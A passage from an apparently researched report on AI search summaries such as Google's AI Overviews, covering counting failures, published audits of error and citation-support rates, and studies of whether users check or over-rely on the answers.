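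| o4-mini, low → high effort | Restore text with altered characters | 20% → 47% | Hou and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% → 94% | Hou and colleagues |

Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family are clearly better, at least at measuring strings. The DeepSeek result is the best evidence that reasoning helps, because V3 and R1 are the same size. R1 used about 100 times as many tokens, averaging 2,102 to V3's 21.

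More reasoning doesn't always help. Qwen3.6 got worse at recognising palindromes when it reasoned, mostly because it rejected real ones. Gemma 4 scored about the same on the easier tasks with reasoning on or off. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy could fall again once a model reasoned for long enough.

None of these studies tested a Gemini model, so they don't show how Flash-Lite or Hydrogen would do. But Qwen3.6, which has only 27 billion parameters, gave the correct length of every string in a test of 400 when reasoning was on. A search engine could therefore get such questions right with a fairly small model if it let the model work through the letters. Today's strongest models can write and run programs, and they should have little trouble with a single word when they do.

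Long counts are still hard without code. When Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model succeeded less than 7% of the time.

The wording of the May questions may have made them harder. "How many p's are in Google?" suggests there is at least one. When Larni and colleagues asked models directly whether an English word contained a letter, every model with at least 27 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time, while the 2-billion-parameter Qwen was right 77.5% of the time. A model that first checked whether the letter was there might have avoided many of the errors that people posted.

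### Counting films, songs and other things in the world

To answer "how many films has she directed?", the system has to find the films before it can count them, because the query doesn't list them. The count will be right only if the system finds every film. Retrieval supplies extracts from a few pages, which are usually enough to answer a question about one fact but may not contain a full list.

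Suppose that the director has made 20 films and the system catches each one with a probability of 0.95. If it catches or misses each film independently, the chance that it catches all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The system is slightly more likely to end up with 19 films (a probability of 0.38). A user would have no reason to doubt that answer. For a 95% chance of a complete list, the system would have to catch each film with a probability of about 0.997.

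Real systems don't miss films independently. If one page lists all 20 and the system retrieves the whole page 95% of the time, it has a complete list 95% of the time. But if it retrieves only an extract listing the first 12, it loses the other eight together. It can also overcount, such as by including a film that she only produced or by listing one film under two titles. Omissions and extra entries sometimes cancel out, so a correct total doesn't prove that the list was right.

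*NGDBench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that answer questions from connected data, includes a typical failure. When asked how many tools a travel-planning task used, a system retrieved some of the records, counted the tools in them and answered 3. The correct answer was 12. In another case, a system correctly answered 1 although it had retrieved only unrelated documents, but 1 is an easy number to guess.

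In the first case, a larger model could at best have noticed that the list looked incomplete and answered "at least three".

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared several retrieval methods on 51 questions and found that the choice of method can matter a great deal. Dense retrieval, which finds passages by comparing embeddings, failed to give the model the necessary evidence for 13 questions, compared with four for the paper's own method, in which the model chooses a series of search and reading steps. Five of the questions required combining items from across the text. Dense retrieval got none of these right, while a simple search for exact words got three. Five questions are too few to rank the methods, but the result makes sense, because a system that picks the few passages closest in meaning to a question will tend to leave out some items on a long list.

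A model can also miscount when it has the complete text. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models could reliably count how often one word occurred in a passage but did much worse when they had to count several words at once. One model that did well on the easier versions scored below 40% with three or more words in long passages. A better model could help with this, but a program that searched the passage would help more.

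A search engine could improve its scores on ordinary question-answering tests and still undercount films. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) notes that most of those tests, including HotpotQA, require only a few supporting passages per question. The paper introduces a benchmark of 362 questions that require a system to find every matching item.

### Using a tool, a database or no summary

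A program is the best way to answer questions about letters, because the query already contains everything the program needs. The search engine has to recognise when to run it, and a list of trigger phrases can easily miss some questions. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) describes a test of a system that answered questions about records of an AI agent's past actions and ran a counting program when a question contained certain keywords. For one type of record, the system got 97.2% of the counts right when the question used "how many times" but only 8.3% when it used "how often", with the same model and records.

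People can ask about spelling in many ways. "Number of p in google" and "is there a p in google" both require checking the letters, but neither contains the words "how many". A small model could probably recognise such questions better than a list of phrases could, without having to count the letters itself.

Programs can help with counts across documents too. *ScalableRAG* (2026) quotes one retrieval system's instructions, which tell the model to extract a list and pass it to a counting tool instead of counting the items itself. The instructions also warn that a document containing a term isn't necessarily about it. The tool should prevent arithmetic mistakes, but the total will still be wrong if the list is incomplete.

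A database is a better source for many such questions because it can count all its matching records. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) gives the example of how many Neal McCoy songs came out on Atlantic Records. The paper's method gives a language model a small part of a database and has it write a question and a matching query. For counting questions, the answer has to come from running the query on the whole database, because the part given to the model may not include every song.

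Google could use its Knowledge Graph in the same way for films, albums or books. The result would be quick and would not depend much on the model's size. But a database can be out of date, and someone has to decide what counts as a film. If a director's entry includes short films and television work, an exact count of the records could still be the wrong answer.

When there is no suitable tool or complete list, a search engine can give a partial answer, such as "at least 12", and link to the list it used. It can also leave out the summary. PC Gamer's writer suspected Google was doing this when the Overview about the p's disappeared from his browser. For a spelling question, the user loses very little, because a dictionary entry among the ordinary links shows all the letters.

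Google has since added a counting tool to Overviews, though for a different kind of search. Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool* (7 September 2026) that searches such as "character counter" now open an interactive counter inside the Overview. Character counters normally measure the length of text that the user types or pastes in. An ordinary program can do this exactly, so the language model doesn't need to count.

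It is not known whether Google added the counter because of the May errors. Schwartz doesn't mention them or quote any explanation from Google. He compares the tool to the weather reports and dictionary definitions that Google already shows on its results page, and expects it to take visitors away from websites that offer the same service. He describes it only in searches for a character counter, so it may not help someone who asks how many p's there are in "Google".

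## Measuring the error rate of a summary service in use

Screenshots of mistakes, such as the claim that "Google" has two p's, show that AI Overviews can fail but not how often. Estimating an error rate requires putting many queries to the live product and checking the answers. Several groups have done this, with very different results. One found that the cited pages failed to support about a ninth of the claims, another a third, and another more than half of the statements it could check. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted.

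### How to run an audit

1. Choose the queries. Test questions with known answers make it easy to judge truth, but few people search for them. Real queries are more realistic, but the auditor then has to establish the right answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, took 2,100 questions from the same day's BBC News reports, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.
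2. Save each summary and the pages it cites at the same time, because both can change within hours.
3. Split the summary into claims. "The museum opened in 1986 and closes at 4 p.m." contains two.
4. Judge separately whether each claim is true and whether a cited page supports it.
5. Check a sample of the judgements by hand.
6. State what each percentage is a percentage of, such as searches, summaries, correct summaries or claims.

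The hand check matters because most large audits use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can shift the result a long way. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of medical answers, used HallOumi, a model from Oumi that labels statements as supported or unsupported by a given text. It labelled 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. The researchers then judged 100 statements themselves and found 67 to be supported. HallOumi had passed 51 of those 67, or 76.1%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass

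0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *p* = 0.567, which matches the paper's corrected figure of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

### Oumi's audit for The New York Times

The best-known audit, which Oumi ran for The New York Times, used 4,326 Google searches taken from SimpleQA. According to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

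*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes Oumi's method. An automated browser ran each search, expanded the Overview and took a screenshot, which another program converted to text. If no Overview appeared, the browser waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. GPT-5 compared the Overview's answer with the one in SimpleQA, and HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi, checked whether the sources supported each sentence.

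Google's citation links usually point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept only the Overviews whose links were all of this kind and whose passages it could find. That left 1,609 Overviews from the Gemini 3 round, or 37% of the 4,326 searches, and the 91% in Webb's account is based on those. The margin of error from chance alone is about 1.4 percentage points. The figure also leaves out Overviews that cited a PDF or a whole page, which may have been right more or less often.

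Of the 1,609 Overviews, 1,472 answered the question correctly. The sources supported every claim in 630 of these correct answers (39% of all Overviews). The other 842 (52%) had at least one unsupported claim. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims.

"Correct" applies only to the requested fact. If the question was when a museum opened, an Overview that gave the right year but the wrong founder would count as correct, so the share of Overviews with a false statement could be well above 9%.

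The 50% in Webb's title is hard to match to these results. Webb defines a trustworthy Overview as one that is correct and fully supported, and 61% failed that test.

### The "56% of correct answers"

The audit found that the links supported the answers less often after the upgrade. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February. Chandler (2026) repeats the February figure in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*.

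In Webb's account, both figures are shares of all the answers, right and wrong, to 158 queries. These were the only queries for which Oumi had reliable Overviews and citations in both rounds:

| Result for the 158 queries | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The share of correct answers with an unsupported claim, calculated out of correct answers only, is 37/89 = 42% for Gemini 2 and 56/94 = 60% for Gemini 3. The press figures were therefore slightly too low, although the increase is about the same.

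The small sample is a bigger problem. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the drop in fully supported answers from 52% to 38% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 25 points. Support probably fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain. We also can't attribute it to the model alone, because Google could have changed its retrieval or the length of its Overviews between October and February.

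Chandler also writes that the ungrounded answers cited sources that didn't support what they asserted, which is stronger than what Oumi found. Overviews in this audit averaged about three claims, and one unsupported claim made an Overview ungrounded. That claim might have been a side detail, in which case a reader could still have used the links to confirm the answer.

### Google's objections and Oumi's replies

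Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for.

In response to the first objection, Webb says that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, the fact-checked selection that Google prefers. That difference would be small compared with an error rate of 40%, but it is a third of an error rate of 9%. If 3% of SimpleQA's own answers were wrong, a search engine whose answers were all correct would appear to be wrong 3% of the time.

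The reply doesn't answer Google's second objection, because SimpleQA Verified draws on the same unusual questions. The Decoder points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed and designed the test for models without web access. Google's objection is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that the true error rate is low. Google has the search logs and could publish the error rate for a random sample of real queries.

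Some readers of the Times article asked how one AI could fairly judge another. Webb answers that AI judges are standard in the industry, including at Google, and that Oumi checked its own by hand. On 25 accurate Overviews, HallOumi had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of about 3%. But the sample is small, and a judge that wrongly flagged one accurate Overview in ten would still flag none of 25 about 7% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues found that the public version of HallOumi was noticeably stricter than people, although HallOumi++ may be better.

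The Decoder also objects that the audit has no baseline. Web pages contain mistakes too, and people misread them. A 9% error rate therefore doesn't show whether users end up with more or fewer false beliefs than if they read the links themselves.

### An audit of trending queries

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by using searches that were trending on Google. They had no list of right answers, so they measured only support. They compared 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews with the full text of the cited pages, and their five labels came out as follows:

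| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear (direct support) | 84.6% |
| Vague (support that requires inference) | 4.4% |
| Omitted (no cited page addresses the claim) | 7.0% |
| Incorrect (a cited page contradicts the claim) | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous (the cited pages conflict) | 1.4% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%. The failures were unevenly spread across Overviews. Every claim had support in 41.9% of them, and fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%.

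The judge was Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, also a cheap, fast model. Two people checked how it had split 100 Overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the judge had missed 273 facts, so about one fact in six never got a verdict. They also checked 20 verdicts for each of the five labels and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous, and one of them was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, which represent almost 83,000 claims. If 5% of all the clear claims were really unsupported, the rate would rise from 11% to about 15%, but it wouldn't change if they were only vague.

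The true share of unsupported claims could also be lower than 11%, because the researchers couldn't download pages from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other social media. Of the omitted and incorrect claims, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

This is a generous assumption, because about 1,400 of the claims contradict another cited page. Even if a Facebook post supported one of them, the sources would conflict and the claim would count as ambiguous. Excusing only the omitted claims gives 6.7%.

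Live information also distorted the results. For weather queries, Overviews gave current temperatures and wind speeds, but the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, sometimes days later. This is probably why only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support. School closures had a similar effect on the education category, and excluding them raised support from 76.9% to 87.7%. After such corrections, support in every category except climate was between 85.9% and 94.8%, and health had the highest.

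### Why one audit found a third and the other a ninth

Both audits tested Overviews in early 2026, after Google moved them to Gemini 3, so a change of model is unlikely to explain why Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims. There are four better explanations.

Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links pointed to. If the museum's page gave the closing time in one paragraph and the link pointed to a different one, the claim would fail. Xu and colleagues searched every cited page in full. Oumi's method better matches what a hurried reader sees after clicking, but Xu and colleagues' method is a fairer test of whether the model made something up. Neither method can show exactly what text Google gave the model.

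The claims were also of different sizes. Oumi judged about three per Overview, and Xu and colleagues about thirteen. A longer claim with several facts in it fails if any one of them lacks support. If each fact has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a claim with three facts fails with a probability of

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30

That is nearly the one-third that Oumi reported. The true effect is smaller if unsupported facts tend to occur together, and some of the difference in numbers may exist only because answers to SimpleQA questions are shorter.

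Oumi's judge, HallOumi++, may also have been stricter. If it made mistakes at the same rate as the version that Agnoli and colleagues tested, correcting for those mistakes would raise Oumi's supported share from 67% to about 86%.

Finally, the questions differed. News sites publish many pages about a trending subject, but an obscure SimpleQA fact may appear on only one or two.

Each of the middle two explanations could account for most of the gap alone, so at least one of them must be weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The results for whole Overviews are much closer. Xu and colleagues found full support in 41.9% of Overviews. Oumi found it in at least 39%, a figure that leaves out any wrong Overviews that also had full support. The two audits therefore broadly agree that more than half of Overviews contain something their cited sources don't support.

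### How often an Overview appears

An error rate for Overviews is of little use for judging searches in general without the activation rate, the share of searches that bring up an AI summary. Xu and colleagues measured an activation rate of 13.7% overall and 64.7% for questions. Without sport, which had a rate of 9.8%, the overall rate would have been 17.8%.

Queries about hobbies and leisure got an Overview 46.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% for science, 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics. The rate was 84.3% for queries that began with "how" and 47.9% for those that began with "who". Overviews appeared for 3.4% of two-word queries and 58.1% of those with six or more words. On 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched, the daily rate reached 32.1%.

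People who type full questions therefore see far more Overviews than people who type a couple of keywords. Health questions show this most clearly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, got an Overview for 84% of 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. Agnoli and colleagues got one for 96.4% of their medical questions in September 2026. The much lower rate for trending health queries is probably due more to shorter queries than to special caution about health.

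Hu and colleagues also found 157 Overviews in the code of the results page that were hidden from the user. About 16% of these had low relevance to the question, compared with 1% of visible Overviews, and they often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently had some way to catch bad answers after the model wrote them, so an audit of visible Overviews measures the combined performance of the model, retrieval and this filter.

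### Medical answers

Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, over three days in September 2026. For each question, doctors had written criteria that awarded points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for false or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against these criteria. In a sample of 3,000 examples, its grades matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another.

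The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for things the Overview left out rather than for false advice. The Overviews' shorter length may have lowered their scores, since OpenAI wrote the test for chatbots that give somewhat longer answers. The Overviews did well on emergencies, advising care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

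For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, and the Overview contained such a claim in 22.2% of cases. One example of harmful advice was to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. These errors affected about 13% of all the Overviews in the study, and the true share could be higher because the doctors can't have anticipated every mistake.

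The Overviews were also poorly supported by their sources. Even after the correction for HallOumi's strictness, the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation. One Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages included this advice. About 9% of Overviews had no citations, and the share was highest for the riskiest questions, at 17.6%.

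Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but only 74 of their health queries produced an Overview, and those queries were simpler. They also accepted support from any page that the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page attached to the statement itself. A correct statement with a misplaced link would therefore count as supported only under Xu and colleagues' test.

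Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an Overview and how accurate it was. Overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest, so checking citations can't replace checking accuracy. The model may have answered largely from its parameters, or the system may have written the answer first and looked for links afterwards. If the model did rely on its parameters, a larger one that knew more medicine might well have done better. The researchers point out that testing this would require running Gemini with and without retrieval.

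Hu and colleagues used a check that needs no doctors. They compared Google's Overviews with its featured snippets, which are passages copied from a single web page to answer the query. Google showed both for 322 of the 1,508 questions, and they were inconsistent in about a third of those cases. They directly contradicted each other, for example with "safe" and "unsafe", in only 1.8% of the pairs. They gave different numbers, such as two ages for the same milestone, in 18.7%, and differed in other ways, such as in the seriousness of a risk, in 11.8%.

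Three people did the labelling by hand and agreed reasonably well. But the 33% isn't an error rate for Overviews, because when an Overview and a snippet disagree, the snippet may be wrong, and when they agree, both may be wrong. The figure also comes from April 2025, before Gemini 3.

### The quality of the cited sources

Reports on the Oumi audit drew attention to the sources that Overviews cite. Among 5,380 cited sources, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. But Facebook's share of the sources was only slightly higher for wrong answers (7%) than for correct ones (5%).

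Xu and colleagues compared the sites cited in AI summaries with the ordinary links for the same query, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. Cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all first-page links. Social media and similar sites made up 14.2% of citations but 49.9% of first-page links.

Overviews seem to cite better sources than the first page of ordinary search results taken as a whole, but few people read the whole page. The first link had an average score of 0.777, against 0.740 for the citations on the same queries, and the first five links scored about the same as the citations. The averages leave out the roughly 40% of cited pages that had no score.

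In the medical audit, Agnoli and colleagues compared the citations in Overviews with only the top five links and found the citations slightly worse. Overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer hospitals and government agencies. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six criteria, such as having an author with credentials. Both this audit and the study by Xu and colleagues found that the top few links were at least as good as the citations, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

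An average error rate also doesn't show how much damage one bad page can do when no other page covers the subject. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, according to the Times, Google also ranked him first and cited the fake championship. Google replied that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't really make. A larger model might have been less likely to accept the championship as real, but it would have had no better page to use.

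### Other AI search products

The largest comparison of AI products on news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which product had written each one, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

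The study left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show one for current news. But the free version of Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, a small model, and Gemini came last by a long way. The EBU's detailed counts give a different picture of why:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
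| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy of the four. (The last column leaves out misquotations, which the study graded separately and included in its headline figure of 20% for accuracy.) Gemini's poor result came almost entirely from the sourcing problems that journalists found, mostly bad citations or no direct source at all. The way Google built the product could easily have caused these problems, but someone who read only the 76% might blame the small model for getting the news wrong.

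Every question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would make this request, and it may have given the assistants more chances to cite something wrongly.

The rate of significant problems varied widely with the kind of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The products also seem to be improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in its previous round. The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, when the answers behind it were more than a year old, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

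An earlier test gave even worse results on a narrower task. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and link. TechRound reports that the excerpts came from 200 articles by 20 publishers, and that an ordinary web search found the right article in its top three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. Most people never ask a search engine to do this, so the 60% measures only how badly the tools attributed news and can't be taken as the error rate of their ordinary answers.

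The Tow Center also found that paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Here again, a product that presumably used a better model did worse because it guessed more often.

AI products can also do better than ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Someone who gets only a list of links won't learn that their question rests on a falsehood unless one of the linked pages corrects it.

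### From an error rate to a number of wrong answers

The New York Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is 571 million an hour, and the number of wrong answers then depends on the activation rate:

| Share of searches with an Overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour, at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million |
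| 50% | 285 million | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million |

Chandler assumed that Google shows an Overview on 50% of searches and calculated 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour, as in the middle row. Google would have to show an Overview on about a fifth of searches to produce even 10 million wrong answers an hour, and nobody outside the company knows whether it does.

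The 9% is the weaker part of the calculation, because most searches are much easier than SimpleQA's questions. Many people only want the weather or the date of a match. To estimate the total properly, one would divide searches into types and add up, for each type,

searches × activation rate × error rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of Overviews answer questions as hard as SimpleQA's and are wrong 9% of the time, while the other 95% are wrong 1% of the time. The overall error rate would be 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.4%. If half of all searches showed an Overview, Google would give 4 million wrong answers an hour instead of 26 million.

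The true number could also be higher than that, and possibly higher than the press figures. Oumi checked only the fact that each question asked for, but an Overview can get that fact right and others wrong. Medical questions and fast-moving news may produce more errors than trivia does. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a count that treats a wrong film date and a wrong dose as equal doesn't measure harm well.

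A better estimate would start with a random sample of real searches, in which queries made more often are proportionally more likely to be picked. None of these audits had such a sample. Hu and colleagues came closest to everyday searches by taking questions from a public set of 10.4 million Bing queries, but they used only two topics and listed each query once, regardless of how many people had searched for it. If the true error rate were 1.4%, checking 10,000 randomly chosen Overviews would measure it to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the work would be finding the right answers, because real searches don't come with them.

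## Finding out whether people check the answers

The audits count wrong answers but don't show whether readers believe them, so researchers have studied readers separately, by recording what people click and by giving volunteers answers known to be false.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

These studies measure three things that are easy to confuse.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured stated trust by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy.

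Researchers can measure reliance, meaning what people do with the AI's answer, by counting how often a person's final answer matches the AI's or how often the person opens a source before answering.

Calibration is how well people's reliance on an AI's answers tracks whether those answers are right. If people accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, they aren't distinguishing between them. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to measure this, so it usually takes an experiment.

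Someone can say in a survey that they distrust AI and still rely on an AI Overview for a museum's opening hours. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) notes that when people say they trust an AI more, they don't necessarily rely on it more.

### Clicks with and without an Overview

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), covers 91,121 visits that 900 American adults made to Google results pages in March 2025. When a page had an Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

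The 1% covers only the first three cited sources, the most that a desktop page then showed without a further click. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen something different in March. The main difficulty is that Overviews tend to appear for questions that a short text can answer, and people might click less after such questions anyway. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but these adjustments can't fully remove the problem.

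In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary links up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The Overview cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

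Agarwal and Sen later revised the 38% to 39.8%. They also swapped the groups after two weeks, and the pattern of clicking reversed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page.

People who saw Overviews were no happier with Google than people who didn't. In both groups, average ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding things were between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5. This result is less convincing than the one on clicks, because people who don't notice that Overviews are gone are unlikely to report missing them. A survey at the end of two weeks might also fail to detect small time savings. Still, a large improvement should have produced some difference in the ratings.

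A third group had to use AI Mode for every search. They clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google, and rated their experience much lower. But many of them left the study or found ways around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The two studies differ on how often people click. With an Overview on the page, Agarwal and Sen's participants opened an outside site on 28% of searches, whereas the Pew figures add up to about 9% of visits. Pew counted only the next page someone opened, and Agarwal and Sen chose active desktop users, which may explain much of the gap. Both found that people rarely used the Overview's links. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an Overview, people opened a cited page about three times per 100 such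 searches.

### Why a missing click proves little

Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves the results page without clicking because the page has already answered the question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a ranking model that improved the click measures but reduced predicted good abandonment, and another change that did the opposite. Anyone evaluating these changes by clicks alone would have misjudged both.

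Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked nothing on 72% of searches that showed an Overview, and on 54% of searches that would have triggered one but didn't show it. So the Overview accounts for 18 of the 72 percentage points, or a quarter of the Overview searches that ended without a click.

People who don't click a link may still have checked the summary. Someone who asked Google about Hulk Hogan's death could have seen from the headline below the AI Overview that the Overview was wrong. Others phone the museum they asked about, already know the answer, or ignore the summary.

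A click doesn't prove that someone checked the answer, because they may want to buy something or read more about the subject. Search Engine Journal reports that roughly 18% of the visits in the experiment ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Even a reader who studies the cited page may find the same mistake there.

Some of the clicks that Overviews prevent seem to lead to real reading. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has said that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and quickly returns. If that were the main effect, the extra clicks in the group without Overviews would have led to shorter visits and more returns to Google. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in either. In some of the lost visits, the reader might therefore have noticed a wrong answer, though nobody has measured how many.

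### Giving people wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

In the first study, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People with access opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

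The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference on those puzzles, a wrong answer cut accuracy by about 27 percentage points among people who consulted it.

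People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so stated trust is some indication of how much people rely on AI.

A second study gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 67.4% of the right advice and 72.3% of the wrong advice, so they showed no sign of being able to tell right from wrong advice. The difference between them and people without a time limit could be due to chance, but many people who use a search engine are also in a hurry.

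Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came closer to the situation of someone reading an Overview. The questions were about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an Overview does:

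| Condition | Said they didn't know | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 35% | 27% |
| AI answer shown | 1% | 7% |
| No AI answer, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, seeing the AI's answer almost eliminated "I don't know" responses and cut correct answers by three-quarters. Some people must have answered wrongly when they would have been right without the AI. In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when people could ask the AI.

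These results would exaggerate the effect of Overviews if people ordinarily trust AI because it is usually right, since someone who has seen nine good answers may reasonably accept the tenth. Participants also saw no ordinary search results beside the AI's answer, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google has used in Search, it often answered correctly but failed on the hardest one.

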